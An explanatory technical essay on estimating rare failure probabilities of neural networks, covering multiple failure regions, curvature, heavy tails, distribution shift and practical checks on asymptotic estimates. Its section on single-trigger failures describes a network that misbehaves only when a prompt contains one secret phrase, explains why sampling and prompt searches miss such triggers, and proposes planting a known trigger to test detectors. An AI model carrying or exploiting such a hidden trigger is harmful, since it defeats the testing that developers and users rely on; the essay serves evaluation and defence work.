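Suppose a network has one flat failure region 5 standard deviations from the mean input and a million nearly independent ones at 6. The table shows their probabilities as the noise weakens.

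| Noise, relative to the original | The one near region | The million farther regions together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.65 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |

By the limit theorem, the near region eventually dominates, but only once the failure probability has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁵, far below anything a developer would measure. At the original noise level, repairing the nearest failure would remove about one failure in 3,400.

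High dimension makes this situation common because many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. In the space of 784-pixel images, two random directions typically lie within about two degrees of a right angle, so a million failure regions in random directions would be nearly independent. Even Bai and colleagues' small image classifier had at least a hundred dominating points.

Curvature can have the same effect without any separate regions. Suppose the network fails whenever the length of the noise vector exceeds 30 standard deviations. The nearest failing input is then at distance 30, which gives an estimate of exp(−30²/2), or about 10⁻¹⁹⁵. But the noise in 784 pixels has a typical length of 28, so the true failure probability is about 0.0025. The estimate is far too low because it uses only the distance to the nearest failure and ignores the enormous number of directions in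 which failures are equally near.

*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports a similar warning by Katafygiotis and Zuev. They argued that in strongly nonlinear problems with many inputs, the region around the nearest failure may contribute little to the failure probability, and importance sampling centred there becomes impractical.

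Asymptotic answers may be less misleading for real image classifiers than for these examples. For each test image, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the noise level at which a network makes 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based search could find. For a flat boundary, the distance is 2.33 times the standard deviation of that noise in one pixel. Most images in two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, came close to this prediction.

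The match covers only an error rate of 1%, so we don't know whether it holds at one in a billion. One network, trained to resist adversarial attacks, was an exception because its nearest known errors were farther away than a flat boundary would imply. Unless the search missed closer errors, random noise makes that network fail more often than the distance suggests. If other defences also move the nearest errors farther away without making the rest less common, forecasts based on the nearest error will underestimate the failure rate most for the networks that developers have worked hardest to protect.

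### Several quantities growing at once

A limit theorem usually lets one quantity grow and holds the others fixed. In *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions*, Katsevich and Katsevich (2025) let the number of inputs d grow along with the squared distance r² to the nearest failure. They proved that the usual formula is accurate if r² is much larger than d², and constructed a case in which the relative error is of order d²/r².

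In one of their Gaussian examples, the leading formula is exp(−r²/2)/(r√(2π)), which doesn't contain d at all. The next term multiplies it by

1 − (d² + 2d + 24)/(24r²).

At ten standard deviations, this lowers the probability by 6% if d is 10. If d is 100, the factor is −3.3, which is impossible, so the expansion has broken down. For a 784-pixel image, the general condition requires distances far above 780 standard deviations, where probabilities are smaller than 10 to the power −133,000.

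The condition is sufficient in general but not always necessary. If the boundary is nearly flat, the error is about 1/r² regardless of the number of inputs. So whether an asymptotic formula works for a network with many inputs depends on the shape of its failure boundary as well as the number of inputs.

Increasing depth can likewise offset the effect of increasing width. Most theorems on wide random networks fix the number of hidden layers L and let the width n grow. In a random ReLU network without biases, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The average fourth power of the output, which measures how heavy its tails are, is therefore (1 + 5/n)^L times the Gaussian value.

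| Hidden layers | Width | Average fourth power, relative to a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 256 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 100 | 131 |

The factor tends to 1 if the width grows first, to infinity if the depth grows first, and to e^(5L/n) if they grow in proportion. A practitioner has to know the network's ratio of depth to width to decide which limit resembles it.

The most common kind of failure can also change with text length. Take the earlier case in which one text in a million slips at the start into a style with 6% bad tokens. A developer who measured failures at 100 and 200 tokens would estimate probabilities of about 0.0034 and 0.00004, nearly all from independent bad tokens. Extrapolating the decay to 1,000 tokens gives about 10⁻¹⁹. The true value is about 10⁻⁶, because the slips account for most failures beyond roughly 300 tokens. Detecting the slips in the short texts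 would have taken many millions of samples.

The definition of failure matters just as much. Longer texts are safer if failure means that 5% of the tokens are bad, but more dangerous if a single bad token is enough. In the second case, if each token has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, about one in a thousand 1,000-token texts will fail. The Bahadur–Rao formula assumes that the share of bad tokens that counts as failure stays fixed as the text grows. *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables* (2012) gives expansions that remain valid when this threshold changes with the length of the text.

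### One large shock

Exponential tilting spreads a deviation over many terms, each a little worse than usual. Rhee (2021) called this pattern the conspiracy principle in the talk *Catastrophe Principle and Avoiding Sharp Minima with Heavy-Tailed SGD*. When the tails are heavy, the catastrophe principle applies instead, and a small number of things go terribly wrong while almost everything else is normal.

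Suppose a system receives 100 independent damage scores, each at least 1, and a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The average total is 150, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A bell curve gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻³¹ that the total exceeds 250. But a single score of about 100 would be enough, and each of the 100 scores has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ of being that large, so the true probability is about 10⁻⁴. Exponential tilting does not work here, because exp(λ × score) has an infinite average for every positive λ.

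Failures of this kind also tend to be more severe. With a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, the nearest failure, at 5 standard deviations, is a good guide to severity because the average failing input is at 5.19. In the damage example, by contrast, totals above 250 average about 300. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, therefore recommend reporting a "Mean Failure Point", the expected severity of failure, beside the nearest failing point. They constructed two structures with the same failure probability, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, but with differently shaped tails in their load distributions.

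The same distinction changes the theory of training. With light-tailed noise, stochastic gradient descent has to climb out of a valley gradually, and in the earlier example halving the step size made this take about 22,000 times as long. Suppose instead that the noise exceeds x with probability 1/x². A single step leaves a valley of half-width w if the noise exceeds w/η, where η is the step size, so the wait is about (w/η)² steps. With w = 1 and η = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps, and halving the step size makes it 40,000. The wait now depends on the valley's width instead of its depth, so the algorithm leaves narrow valleys soonest. Rhee announced a proof that, under certain structural conditions, heavy-tailed gradient descent avoids sharp minima completely. Applying this result to a particular training run still requires measuring the noise in that run.

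Parulekar and Liu found more direct evidence of heavy tails in activations. In their small language models, a few coordinates of the activations vary orders of magnitude more than the rest, as other researchers had found in large models. When they tuned their splitting method, versions based on a Gaussian had a median loss 5.12 times as high as matching versions based on a Student-t distribution.

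Heavy-tailed and Gaussian distributions can be hard to tell apart in ordinary data. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, exceeds two standard deviations 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a Gaussian. At six standard deviations, the probabilities are 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹. But heavy tails in a real network must end somewhere, because a finite vocabulary and context window allow only finitely many activations. A power law fitted to the observed range may therefore overestimate the most extreme probabilities, while a Gaussian may underestimate them.

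### Failures with a single trigger

A rate function is defined for a sequence of systems, and a trained network is only one system. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ is about exp(−20.7), which is compatible with a rate of 0.207 and a size of 100, or a rate of 0.0207 and a size of 1,000. We can't tell from one measurement what would happen if the size doubled. A developer could train networks of several widths and compare them, but each would learn different weights, and a fault in one may be absent from the next.

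A developer can sometimes vary a quantity, such as the noise level or the length of the answer, without retraining. This works when failure becomes gradually more likely as the quantity changes, but not for a network that misbehaves only when a prompt contains one specific phrase.

Suppose the trigger is a phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, at a fixed place in the prompt, and that four correct tokens have no effect at all. The probability p that random tokens match it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. If the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, tilting by λ raises the failure probability to

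pe^λ / (1 − p + pe^λ).

This probability is below one in a million at λ = 40, 1.6% at λ = 50, and about one half at λ = 54. The tilted distribution hardly changes over most of the range and then switches abruptly, so tilting and splitting cannot approach the rare outputs gradually, as with the network that checks a hash.

A network might respond weakly to part of its trigger. The target's logit would then rise before the network failed, and a search could find the trigger. But the prompt searches that Parulekar and Liu tested often returned an estimate of zero even for tokens that random prompts do produce, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that no trigger exists.

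Direct testing still gives an upper bound on the failure rate for one distribution of prompts, whatever causes the failures. But that bound offers little protection against someone who knows the phrase.

### When the inputs change

Rare-event probabilities are unusually sensitive to the input distribution. Suppose the input noise is Gaussian and a flat failure region lies 5 standard deviations from the mean. Increasing the noise's standard deviation by 10% raises the failure probability almost tenfold. Moving the mean one standard deviation towards the region raises it by a factor of 110. In a 784-pixel image, that shift would be hard to notice because the noise vector is typically about 28 standard deviations long.

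The rarer an event is, the more sensitive its probability is to small changes in the chance of a bad token. If that chance rises from 0.01 to 0.012, failures become roughly twice as common in texts of 100 tokens and more than a thousand times as common in texts of 1,000 tokens.

An adversary can cause an error with a much smaller change to the input than random noise typically does. Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier for images with 3,072 numbers each. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an image a distance of about 5.54. If 1% of such noisy images cause errors, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original, less than a twentieth of that distance.

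The isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about Gaussian distributions, applies to a network of any shape. It implies that with the same noise and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. At an error rate of one in a billion, at least half would still lie within 0.60. A network can therefore be highly reliable under random noise and still have a failure close to almost every image.

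Relative entropy gives a way to limit how much a change in traffic can matter. If failures have probability p under the old inputs and q under the new ones, the relative entropy of the new distribution from the old is at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

To raise a failure probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10%, the traffic must change by a relative entropy of at least 1.75 nats. Raising it to one in a thousand takes only 0.013 nats, the same as moving a bell curve by a sixth of its standard deviation. This could happen if one user in a thousand learned a trigger and used it every time. Most changes of that size would do much less harm, but monitoring average traffic would not rule out the harmful one.

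### Checks before relying on an estimate

The simplest check is to compare the asymptotic formula with direct sampling at sizes where failures are still common enough to count. If the ratio between them changes steadily with size, a prefactor is probably missing. The comparison needs at least two sizes because a wrong exponent and a missing prefactor look the same at a single size.

For Gaussian inputs, varying the noise level also shows whether the nearest failure is the typical one. If the failure boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a plot of −ln P against 1/σ², where σ is the noise level relative to the original, has a slope of about r²/2. In the example with a million farther regions, the nearest failure is 5 standard deviations away and would give a slope of 12.5, but the slope near the original noise level is about 18. A slope well above the value for the nearest failure means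 that most failures come from somewhere else.

Li and colleagues state a condition that an engineer can turn into another test. Plain tilting is efficient only if the dominating point a is the failing input nearest to −a, its mirror image about the mean. When the failures are |x| ≥ 5 and the proposal is centred at 5, a search from −5 immediately finds a failure at −5 itself, which exposes the missed region. In a large network, neither the search for a nor the search from −a is guaranteed to find the nearest failure, but finding one closer than a proves there is a problem.

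Repeated runs of one sampler are a poor substitute for a second method, because every run may miss the same important neighbourhood of failures. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes that any technique that misses such a neighbourhood will tend to underestimate the probability. Multilevel splitting is a useful comparison because it needs no dominating point. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) reports fairly accurate results from a form of splitting on a problem with 1,000 inputs, though the boundary was flat, which is an easy case.

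A developer can check for heavy tails by calculating how much of each of the most extreme observed scores comes from its largest single term. If that share rises as the scores become more extreme, single shocks are the likely cause, and tilting is then unsafe. Comparing estimates from a Gaussian fit and a heavier-tailed fit shows how much the answer depends on the assumed tail.

A developer can test whether a method can detect triggers by training a copy of the network to fail on a known secret phrase. If the method also returns zero for the copy, its zero for the original is not evidence that the original has no such trigger. Finally, the developer should repeat the estimate with plausible changes to the inputs, including prompts from people trying to cause the failure. If the answer varies by a factor of a thousand between reasonable input distributions, reducing the sampling error to 10%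 on one of them does little to reduce the overall uncertainty.
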